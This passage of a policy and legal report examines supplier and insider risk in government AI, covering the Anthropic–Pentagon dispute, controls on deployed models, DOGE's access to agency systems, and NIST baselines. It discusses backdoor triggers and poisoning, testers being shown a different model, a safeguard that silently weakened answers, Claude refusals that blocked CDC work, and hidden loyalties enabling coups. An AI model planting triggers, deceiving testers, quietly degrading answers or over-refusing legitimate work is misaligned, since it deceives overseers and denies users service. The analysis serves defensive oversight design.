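| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation | Anthropic only provides the model. It cannot reach, alter or shut down a deployed copy, or see the Pentagon's prompts |
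| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model is static. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it |
| Claude is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests |

The evidence in the right-hand column came from Anthropic. The government had the chance to contradict it but offered no evidence of its own, and its lawyers backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An independent inspection of the systems would have been better evidence. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the machines, so their engineers would have been the most likely to notice if Claude had been exchanging messages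 with Anthropic.

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer. The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

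The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, covers national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She found it undisputed that the company had no access to deployed models. The government's only remaining ground was its statement that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

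She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage by the company.

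The second law, section 4713 of Title 41, has a wider definition, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of Claude under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, said the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

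Those reasons concern what Anthropic puts into Claude before delivery and whether the customer can rely on the result. None of them requires Anthropic to be connected to a running model, so Lin's finding about access and the appeals court's ruling can both be right.

The two courts disagree about motive. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Lin was also judging broader measures, including an order that barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

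Lin and Katsas also seem to have read one episode differently. According to the Northern District of California, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin considered this weak evidence of a threat. Katsas apparently had the same operation in mind when he wrote about the department's uncertainty. A commander could reasonably be uneasy about such a question even if the executive had no power over the model.

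Judge Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is probably missing a "not", because that would be an odd reason to disagree with the majority.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On the other side, Thayer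 (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

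### Three powers and their controls

Before excluding a supplier, both laws require the Pentagon to determine that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the department had considered. The choice of measure depends on which power the supplier has:

| Power | The customer or its cloud provider runs a fixed copy | The supplier hosts the model | Main controls |
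|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a running model | Not possible without a connection or a login | Possible at any time | Blocked connections and hash checks for a fixed copy; repeated tests for a hosted model |
| Shaping the next version | Possible | Possible | Testing before approval, and the right to keep the old version |
| Withholding service | The supplier can refuse new versions and support | The supplier can stop the answers at once | Notice periods and a tested second supplier |

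### Changing a running model

Ordinary use does not alter a model's weights. If the Pentagon blocks all traffic between Anthropic and the machines running the model, and checks the weights' hash each time the model starts, Anthropic cannot make the mid-operation change that Michael feared.

The program that runs the weights needs a separate check because it is ordinary software, which a supplier could write to stop on a certain date or when it cannot reach a licence server. Nothing in Lin's account suggests Anthropic did this, but a customer can test for it by running the whole system for a week with the network cable unplugged and the clock set a year ahead.

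Administrators can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by editing its prompt, documents or tools. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, so some of those companies' engineers probably could have changed how Claude behaved during an operation. Designating Anthropic did not remove that ability. Those engineers need the same controls as any other administrator.

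Suppliers' staff can influence a system without a login. If an Anthropic engineer recommends a new prompt and the person who installs it doesn't understand it, the Pentagon has the same problem it had with Microsoft's escorts.

Lin's finding applies only to Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safety filters in its classified deployment. The Pentagon may therefore have replaced a supplier that could not change its running model with one that can change part of the running system. The switch may be sensible if the department trusts OpenAI more, but the department should then require a government employee to approve each filter update before it takes effect.

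### Shaping the next version

Anthropic cannot access an old copy of Claude, but it has full control over how it trains the replacement. The D.C. Circuit focused on this power. Katsas noted that Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a written constitution whose principles include weighing helpfulness against harm.

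These restrictions can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the CDC thought anyone had caused it maliciously or even carelessly, but an unintended refusal can stop a scientist's work just as a deliberate one would.

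A model that gives a worse answer without any sign of it is harder to deal with than one that refuses, because a refusal is visible. According to Lawfare, the government told Lin's court that it was concerned about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products.

An episode in June 2026 gives that concern some support. Willison (2026) described an outcry over a safeguard in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Fable 5. The safeguard was meant to "limit effectiveness", without notifying the user, when it detected requests about developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, a technical document published with the model. After the protests, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

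With that safeguard, Anthropic had chosen to give some users weaker answers without telling them, and a customer that read only the contract would not have known. But the safeguard had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, and a company planning sabotage would be very unlikely to describe it in a public document.

A government customer can require the supplier to list every subject on which it has trained the model to refuse or hold back, and can treat an omission as a breach of contract. The customer should also have the right to reject a new version and keep the old one. When a new version arrives, the testers can compare it with the old one on past work, as they would when testing a new prompt.

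### Looking for a behaviour that someone has hidden

According to Anthropic's evidence, evaluators test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with human responses and set baselines. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon never explained why such tests would miss drift or a hidden bias.

Testers who replay past prompts should catch a fault that appears often. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears whenever a prompt touches on a certain subject, which one real prompt in 10,000 does. If the testers replay 20,000 past prompts, they have about an 86% chance of including at least one that triggers it. They also have to notice the behaviour, which is easy if the model refuses to answer. But if it only leaves one relevant report out of a summary, and a tester would spot the gap one time in ten, the chance of catching it falls to about 18%.

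A secret phrase is much harder to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. A system that tried 1,000 a second would need about 29 days to test them all, and nearly 4,000 years to test every three-word phrase. Planting such a trigger may take only a few hundred documents, as the poisoning studies found.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could instead teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. Michael could have cited this work to support his concern about backdoors, though it applies equally to every other supplier's models.

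Testers do better when they can look inside a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The three teams that could study the weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. With only one model and four teams, the result is suggestive. The Pentagon's evaluators, as Lin described their work, are mostly in the fourth team's position. Having the weights on a government server may not help them unless the contract allows them to examine the model's internals, and they would still need the supplier's training records.

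The supplier cannot see or write the prompts on a classified network, which makes it hard to choose a trigger. A rare phrase will never appear there unless an accomplice types it, and a common one will probably turn up in testing. The dangerous triggers are in between, such as a place name that users rarely mention in peacetime but often mention once a war starts. Evaluators can look for these by writing prompts about operations that have not happened yet, and they should keep those prompts from the supplier. They can also test for date triggers by giving the model a future date, since it has no clock and gets the date from its prompt or the software around it.

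None of this can prove that a model is free of planted behaviour. For the most serious tasks, the customer can send the same question to another supplier's model and have a person review any disagreement. Two companies are unlikely to have planted the same behaviour, though their models may make the same accidental errors.

### Withholding service

A supplier that cannot switch off a deployed model can still refuse to improve it or to help when something breaks. The old copy keeps working, but it lacks information about events after its training, and users may soon want something newer.

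Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond those restrictions. Still, a commander who had to wait for a company's permission would have had good reason to object. This was a power to withhold permission, and the way to deal with it is to settle the terms before signing or choose another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

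Anthropic did not cut off the Pentagon's access to Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government's own orders caused the sudden losses of service. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, said it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform immediately, and the government's personnel office also blocked Claude. By the end of the following week the Treasury no longer had it. The Pentagon, which depended on Claude for classified work, gave itself six months to stop using it.

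An agency needs the same preparations whoever ends the service. The contract can give the agency the right to keep using the delivered version, with security fixes, for, say, a year after a dispute. The agency can also keep a second model tested and ready, with prompts adapted to it. Staff should occasionally run real work on that model for a day, because a prompt written for one model often produces different results on another.

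The law can also limit this power. The Defense Production Act threat suggests the government might try to compel a company to supply a model. It is less clear whether the government could make the company train a new one without its usual restrictions. Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

### When the supplier hosts the model

Almost none of Anthropic's evidence about deployed models would help a supplier that runs the model on its own machines, because that supplier can change the system between questions.

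Testing before deployment is less useful here because the supplier can see which customer's key came with a request, and could give the testers one version of the model and the caseworkers another. Many suppliers let customers request a specific dated version, but the customer never receives the model file, so it cannot compute the file's hash to confirm which version it is using and has to trust the supplier.

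If the benefits agency's assistant ran on such a service, the agency could send it the same 200 old claims every night and compare its recommendations with stored answers. The claims would go through the account caseworkers use, mixed in with real work. Suppose about four recommendations normally differ from the stored answers, because models vary a little from run to run. A night with 20 differences would mean something had changed, and the agency could send claims to its second model while it asked the supplier what. But a change that altered one recommendation in a hundred would add only about two differences, which staff could easily mistake for chance. The agency should replace the test claims regularly so that nobody at the supplier can learn to recognise them.

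### Suppliers have insiders too

Michael's memorandum was about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic as a company. But even if a company's leaders intend to keep their promises, an employee may not.

On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and the engineer is not accused of tampering with a model. ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A court has yet to decide the case.

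Still, someone could learn from a recording of the right meeting who approves a release or when a new version will go to the Pentagon. An outsider might learn similar things from internal messages like those Cathedral reached at Anthropic. An insider with access to training could go further and plant a behaviour without the knowledge of the supplier's leaders. The Pentagon therefore has as much reason to test the next version of ChatGPT or Grok for hidden behaviour as it had to test Claude, even though their suppliers accepted its terms.

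## Access ordered by senior officials: DOGE in 2025

Most insiders have to bypass an agency's controls, but a senior official can order staff to make an exception, which the log will show as an approved change.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. He required agency heads to set up DOGE teams and give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Disputes followed at the Treasury, the National Labor Relations Board and the Social Security Administration, all about systems that hold data rather than AI models.

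### The Treasury: write access by mistake

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles about 88% of federal payments. In January 2025 the Treasury appointed two DOGE employees to study how the bureau makes payments and to flag foreign aid payments for review. One was Marko Elez, who accidentally published an xAI key that July. The DOGE team asked for access to the payment systems, and the bureau's system managers and security officers approved it.

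Officials meant to let Elez read the data but not change it. On 31 January, however, an administrator gave his account write access to the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to submit their payments. Normally one person must enter each submission and another must certify it, but someone who can write to the underlying database might get round that rule. Elez could have used his account to change payment amounts, according to *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

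Bureau staff corrected the mistake the next day. Elez first opened the database on 5 February, in a guided session, so he never used the extra permission. According to Fortune (2025), bureau official Joseph Gioeli swore that, as far as the bureau knew, Elez never realised he had it.

The Treasury invited suspicion by changing its account of the access. According to Fortune, it first called the access read-only, then admitted that a DOGE employee had briefly been able to edit code, and then said this was an accident. The audits support the explanation that it was an accident. Treasury officials told GAO that the requester had amended the request several times and that the final entry for this system, "read/write", confused the administrator. The bureau had no step for comparing the access it granted with the access it had approved.

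GAO examined 14 controls for DOGE users and found that the bureau had fully implemented only five. Elez got access without signing the security rules, because staff assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed them. He also emailed the names and payment amounts of more than 350 people to DOGE staff at another agency, without approval or proper encryption. The bureau found out when it examined his laptop after he resigned.

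The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) is more favorable than GAO's audit, though their factual findings mostly match. The inspector general checked 20 users and found that the bureau had followed its access procedures for 19, whereas GAO looked only at DOGE staff. The controls worked for people who went through the usual onboarding, which Elez had skipped.

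The second DOGE employee, who was also given the duties of a senior Treasury official, had no account. Bureau staff opened the payment systems and showed whatever data the employee requested. The logs therefore record only the staff's accounts, and the bureau cannot list what the employee saw. Microsoft's escorts created the same gap when they typed other people's commands.

### The labor board: a disputed visit

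The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles disputes between employers, workers and unions. Daniel Berulis, who helped run its cloud systems, says DOGE staff arrived in early March 2025. His sworn declaration is in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

According to Berulis, an assistant chief information officer phoned him on 3 March and passed on instructions for the board to give DOGE "tenant owner" accounts and keep no record of creating them. These accounts let users read, copy and alter almost everything. Berulis did not hear the original order and does not say who gave it.

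If Berulis is right, the order bypassed a working system for privileged access management. He himself had to give a reason and get approval for high-level access, which lasted an hour at most. The board also had limited roles designed for auditors, but he says that using those instead "was not open to discussion".

Over the next few days he found a monitoring tool switched off, records missing and MFA rules weakened, and saw about 10 gigabytes leave the case system. Someone with a Russian internet address tried more than 20 times to log in to a new account, apparently with the right password, but a rule against foreign logins blocked the attempts. He says that in early April he and the security chief learned of an order to abandon their report to the government's incident-response team.

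The board, however, told GAO that DOGE first contacted it on 15 April, the day after Berulis signed his declaration. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers two DOGE staff assigned to the board from 16 April to 25 July. They asked for access to seven personnel systems but never collected their laptops or signed in. GAO did not examine March, to avoid overlapping with the work of the board's inspector general, so its findings cannot show whether Berulis is right.

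The board deleted the pair's accounts on individual systems before GAO could check what the accounts allowed. According to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), this meant that the records of what DOGE staff had viewed were gone. That seems overstated, because GAO still had the sign-in logs for the network accounts the pair would have had to sign in to first.

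Krebs on Security (2025) provides a little outside support for Berulis. It found that one of the code packages he says the DOGE accounts downloaded closely resembled a program Elez had published that January, though other people could have used such code too. Berulis wrote that he could not prove what data had left, because the logs were missing and the board's tools were immature. The inspector general was still investigating in July 2026.

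### Social Security: new leaders approve the access

Nobody disputes that leaders of the Social Security Administration (SSA) approved DOGE's access. According to a federal appeals court opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026), DOGE staff asked for records that identified people, career officials resisted and then resigned, and a new acting head granted the request.

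DOGE's access was an exception to the principle of least privilege. A former acting chief of staff told the trial court that SSA fraud reviews normally start with anonymised data, and that reviewers see personal details only in files that look suspicious.

Two unions and an advocacy group sued. In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander limited DOGE to anonymised data but allowed it particular records if it explained in writing why it needed them. The Supreme Court suspended her order in June.

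In January 2026 the government corrected evidence it had given her. Democracy Forward (2026) listed some of the admissions in a filing for the plaintiffs. A DOGE team member had emailed a file that probably contained SSA data to DOGE staff elsewhere, and SSA had given some of the team access to data while an earlier court order restricted it. According to *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Larson, staff had also shared data through an outside server that SSA had not approved, and the agency could not tell what was on it. SSA had denied a whistleblower's earlier allegations about its data.

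A DOGE team member had also signed a data-sharing agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn state election results. The Social Security Administration (SSA) later told senators that the signer was its acting chief information officer, who was responsible for the agency's computer systems. SSA referred two employees for possible illegal political activity, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026), but a referral is not a finding of guilt. The government's lawyers argued that most of the corrections only clarified who had access and how SSA had complied with the court.

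No court has issued a final ruling on whether the access was lawful. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander's *Order* (2026) of 26 June rejected the motion, so the plaintiffs can keep gathering evidence.

### The case for the president's authority

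The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president can find out what it does and change it. On this view, career staff who refuse access to an elected president's team are blocking what the public voted for. The order was public, and the agency heads who carried it out had authority over their systems. A White House spokesperson told NPR (2025) that the DOGE team had been "extremely public and transparent".

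Treasury's payment systems also had real problems. The department's inspector general found more than 560,000 payments over two months, worth about $23 billion, with plainly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as ones containing letters. The bureau's international payment system had never checked payees against the government's list of debtors since it opened in 2004. Neither fact proves fraud. A reviewer would struggle to establish from anonymised data whether a particular payee exists, but would need only to read the full records, not to change them.

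At an early stage of *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the DOGE team access "in order for those members to do their work". The majority listed the usual factors for suspending a lower court's order, which include the likelihood of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest, and found that they favoured the government. It did not explain how it had weighed each factor, and it did not rule that the access was lawful.

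Justice Kagan would have refused the request. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that the government had shown no harm from waiting, because Hollander's order already let DOGE use anonymised data. None of the justices had seen the corrections, which came seven months later.

In April 2026 the full appeals court cancelled Hollander's restrictions because the plaintiffs might still win damages or a permanent order at the end of the case. Some of the judges who agreed with the result thought the Supreme Court's order had already settled the matter. Six other judges dissented in part and wrote that the corrections showed DOGE staff acting without SSA's knowledge.

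### The same order for an AI model

Suppose 40 offices use the benefits agency's assistant, each handling 2,000 claims a week, and the head of the department orders the agency to give an adviser administrator access. The adviser adds one line to the system prompt, and the share of claims held for checks rises from 10% to 15%. The change takes effect in every office on the same day and delays payment to 4,000 more households a week.

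Somebody with write access to a payment database could do as much damage with a short script. That damage would be much easier to detect than extra holds, because people notice when their money doesn't arrive and an older copy of the database would show what had changed.

The agency could check for unfair treatment by keeping the previous version running in the background on a sample of the same claims, without using its answers, and comparing how many claims each version holds. Comparing offices, as auditors often do, would not work because all 40 would change together. The adviser could order the version comparison switched off, so somebody outside the department would need to know if it stopped.

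Human staff can also object to an order. The officials who resigned from SSA briefly delayed the access, which an AI model that follows its prompt would not do.

### The argument about hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, took this concern much further in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can stop a coup by refusing.
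2. AI systems may become able to do much of those people's work.
3. Whoever controls such a system can make it loyal to one person rather than to the law.
4. That loyalty can be hidden. It can also spread, because many offices may use the same model and AI systems help to build their successors.
5. A small group could therefore seize or keep power with very little help from other people.

They expect that a head of state could demand loyalty openly. With hidden loyalties, they worry most about the leaders of AI companies, who control training.

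Many historical cases support the first premise, though SSA's leaders replaced the people who refused. The second is a forecast. Caseworkers still sign the benefits agency's decisions, so the danger depends on how much authority agencies hand over. The third is already true in a crude way, as the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt showed.

The fourth premise has partial support. The models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their hidden behaviour through safety training, but that behaviour depended on a fixed trigger. A loyal model would have a much harder task. It would have to work out what its master wanted in new situations, conceal its loyalty from testers and pass that loyalty on to its successor.

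Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts check for hidden loyalties, and protect training even from their own senior staff. They want governments to forbid partisan use of official AI, buy military systems from several suppliers, and make sure no one person directs enough of those systems to stage a coup.

One objection is that a coup also needs buildings, money and a public that gives in. This is persuasive for present systems but less so if AI takes over more of the work of soldiers and officials. A better objection, at least for government, is that a leader with legal authority may not need to hide anything. DOGE got its access through a published order, and a test for secret loyalties would not flag an instruction that the agency had openly approved.

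The hardest question is who decides which orders a model should refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should obey their superiors only within the law. But appeals judges voted nine to six to keep Hollander's restrictions in force during the appeal, and the Supreme Court then suspended them, so a model would have had to guess what the law allowed. The proposal works better for clear cases, such as an order to falsify election results, and the paper does stress core constitutional and criminal law.

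Anthropic has since adopted a version of the idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. That reassures people who fear a coup, but the Pentagon might reasonably see it as a private company deciding when an elected government's software will disobey. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it, so a government version may behave differently.

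### Who can check an order from the top

Dual authorisation gives little protection if the same superior can replace both people involved. An approver outside the chain of command is harder to pressure. Hollander's order worked somewhat like this, since it required DOGE to explain in writing why it needed each set of identifiable records.

Such an approver is hard to find in the United States because executive agencies answer to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the head of GAO, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. GAO therefore probably could not hold a veto over changes to an agency's model. A supplier could hold one, but suppliers are not elected.

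GAO could more easily hold copies of the logs. Each time somebody changed the assistant's prompt, model version or permissions, the software would send GAO a hash and an encrypted copy of the new text or setting, along with the name of the person who ordered the change. The log would contain no claimants' records. Sending copies to GAO would not stop a bad order, but the agency could no longer delete the only evidence, and GAO would notice if the entries stopped. At the NLRB, a copy like this might have shown within days whether anyone had created powerful accounts in March. GAO would have to guard the copies well, since an intruder could learn a lot from a list of every agency's changes.

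Federal law already protects employees who refuse an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation. Turning that protection into a duty would give nervous staff a stronger justification for refusing a superior, but it would require them to judge questions on which courts disagreed. A duty to refuse works best if it is limited to requests that staff can easily recognize, such as one for an account with no log. An administrator would recognize that request even without knowing whether DOGE may read a record.

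Inspectors general can question officials and read records, but they usually investigate after the event. The Treasury's inspector general reported 16 months after the mistaken access. Inspectors general also depend on the president they may have to criticise. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate those who had sued. An inspector general with a political background can still be useful. The Labor Department's inspector general, a former Republican congressman, published a critical report on Trump's former labor secretary, according to NPR's *4 things investigators learned about the dysfunction at Trump's Labor Department* (2026). Greenblatt, one of the inspectors general Trump had dismissed, credited the Labor inspector general with letting the inquiry finish in *Statement on Labor Department IG Report*.

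Outside logs interfere least with an elected leader, so agencies should start with them. A new government is entitled to make the benefits assistant stricter by rewriting the policy manual, publishing the new rule and ordering the agency to update the prompt. An independent reviewer would then check only that the new prompt matches the published rule and that logging still works. The reviewer should have a short deadline, say two days, or opponents inside the agency could use the review to stall a policy they dislike. If the reviewer objects, the department head could still go ahead, but would have to sign the order personally, and the objection would go to Congress the same day.

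## What official rules require of AI administrators

The rules that affect AI administrators are a mixture of laws, policies binding on government agencies, and optional advice. For example, NIST's catalogue of controls includes having two people approve every prompt change and recording administrators' sessions, but most federal agencies do not have to use either.

### How a catalogue becomes binding

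The catalogue, usually called SP 800-53, is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. On its own it is only a guideline. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires agencies to protect their systems, and Circular A-130, a White House policy, requires them to use a minimum set of controls from the catalogue. According to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), this duty also applies to systems that a contractor runs for an agency. It therefore covers the benefits agency's assistant and the contractor's platform administrator. It would not normally cover the network on which the supplier trains its models, because the supplier runs that network for itself.

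The agency first categorises the system by rating the harm from a leak (confidentiality), a wrongful change (integrity) and an outage (availability) as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. The benefits agency might rate outages low, because caseworkers can decide claims without the assistant for a day. It might rate leaks and wrongful changes moderate, because claimants' records are private and a wrong recommendation can delay a household's rent, and the assistant would then be a moderate system.

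Next, the agency selects NIST's list of controls for that level, called the baseline, and tailors it. It can add controls, and it can drop or replace some if it records a good reason. For example, NIST accepts that a small organisation may not be able to separate duties and may audit its staff more often instead. The agency also sets the details that many controls leave open, such as a time limit or a list of commands.

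Assessors then test whether the controls work. They must be independent for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. Only the high baseline includes specialised assessments, which can cover insider threats or have a tester act as a malicious user.

Finally, a senior official authorises the system to operate and accepts the remaining risk. The official must be a federal employee, so an agency cannot leave the decision to its contractor. NIST also describes joint authorisation, in which an official from another organisation must approve the system too, but no baseline includes it. Joint authorisation would give an agency some of the outside scrutiny that was missing when Social Security's new leaders approved DOGE's access, though the second official would approve the whole system, not each change to it.

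NIST's standards do not bind national security systems, such as the Pentagon's classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues separate instructions for those. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) explains how to categorize a system and select its security controls, and it builds on NIST's control catalogue.

### What the baselines leave optional

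NIST's tables show which baselines include the main controls on administrators. A number in brackets marks an addition to a basic control.

| Subject | Control | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA for privileged accounts | IA-2(1) | Low, moderate, high |
| Restricting privileged accounts to particular staff or roles | AC-6(5) | Moderate, high |
| Monitoring who holds privileged roles | AC-2(7) | None |
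| Dual authorisation for chosen commands | AC-3(2) | None |
| Limits on who can change the system | CM-5 | Low, moderate, high |
| Software that enforces and records those limits | CM-5(1) | High |
| Dual authorisation for changes | CM-5(4) | None |
| Signed software components | CM-14 | None |
| Session audit (recording or viewing a user's session) | AU-14 | None |
| Remote maintenance | MA-4 | Low, moderate, high |
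| Extra logging and review of remote maintenance | MA-4(1) | None |
| Ending access when staff leave | PS-4 | Low, moderate, high |
| Automating that step | PS-4(2) | High |

An agency must therefore use multi-factor authentication for its administrators, which White House policy says must resist phishing, and must limit who can change a system. But the rules allow it to run even a high-impact system without dual authorisation or session recording.

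NIST explains that the baselines are built on assumptions about a typical system and do not account for insider threats. NIST writes that an agency facing such threats probably needs additional controls, which it can add when it tailors the baseline. Every agency with administrators probably has some insider risk, so in practice this advice applies to all of them. NIST (2025) updated the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change the baselines.

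Dual authorisation should be the first control added for the benefits assistant. Under NIST's version, the agency lists the commands that need approval from two people. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and considering the danger of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response.

Even the compulsory controls depend heavily on what the agency writes in its plans. Systems rated moderate or high impact need change control, but the agency decides which kinds of change it covers. If its plan covers software releases but not system prompts, the edit that *j.ortiz* made at 18:42 may not have needed approval.

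The integrity rating also affects which controls the agency must keep. If the agency considers only the privacy of claimants' records and rates the impact of wrongful changes as low, the assistant is still a moderate system overall. But the agency may be able to drop the control that detects unauthorised changes to software and data, because NIST lists it among those that protect only integrity. NIST allows this only if a risk assessment supports it, so an official reviewing the plan should check all three ratings.

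The control on staff departures lets the agency set its own deadline for disabling access. A one-day deadline would comply, even though Muneeb Akhter needed only about an hour to do his damage. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the agency must also disable the account of anyone who poses a significant risk, again within a time it chooses. NIST has in mind people who, according to reliable evidence, intend harm or will be used by an adversary to cause it. It is debatable whether the FDIC's warning about the twins would have counted as such evidence, since their convictions showed what they had done ten years earlier.

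### NIST's unfinished AI overlays

An overlay is a set of controls already tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five overlays for AI, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

NIST's overlays for AI systems are running late. NIST originally aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline of one overlay instead. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and final versions of the whole series in 2027, if it had the resources. In early December, NIST's page for the project, now called COSIS, still listed no draft newer than the January outline.

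The outline covers predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome from past data. NIST's two examples are software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. Several of the outline's proposals would also suit the benefits assistant. Least privilege would apply to AI agents, services and training pipelines as well as to people. Each pipeline would have a unique identity and could reach only the datasets, model files and computers it needs. Such limits might have kept interns at ByteDance from stopping one another's training.

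NIST also proposes that the record of a system's approved configuration include the model's settings and data pipelines. The agency would analyse the effect of a change before making it, because even minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior". Monitoring software would track every interaction with the training data. These proposals would make it harder for an administrator to argue that a change to the model's settings was too small to need review.

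The outline assumes that the agency already has the moderate baseline, so it starts with what that baseline lacks. Its proposed controls do not include dual authorisation, session audit or signed components, though NIST describes the list as incomplete. It also does not mention system prompts, presumably because predictive systems rarely have them. The overlay on generative AI will have to cover those.

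Even a finished overlay will be advice unless the White House or an agency makes it mandatory. NIST has said that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. An agency can add system prompts, retrieved documents and model versions to its own change-control list without waiting for the overlay. NIST (2025) is also writing a broader guide, the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and published a preliminary draft in December 2025.

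### Advice from the NSA and its partners

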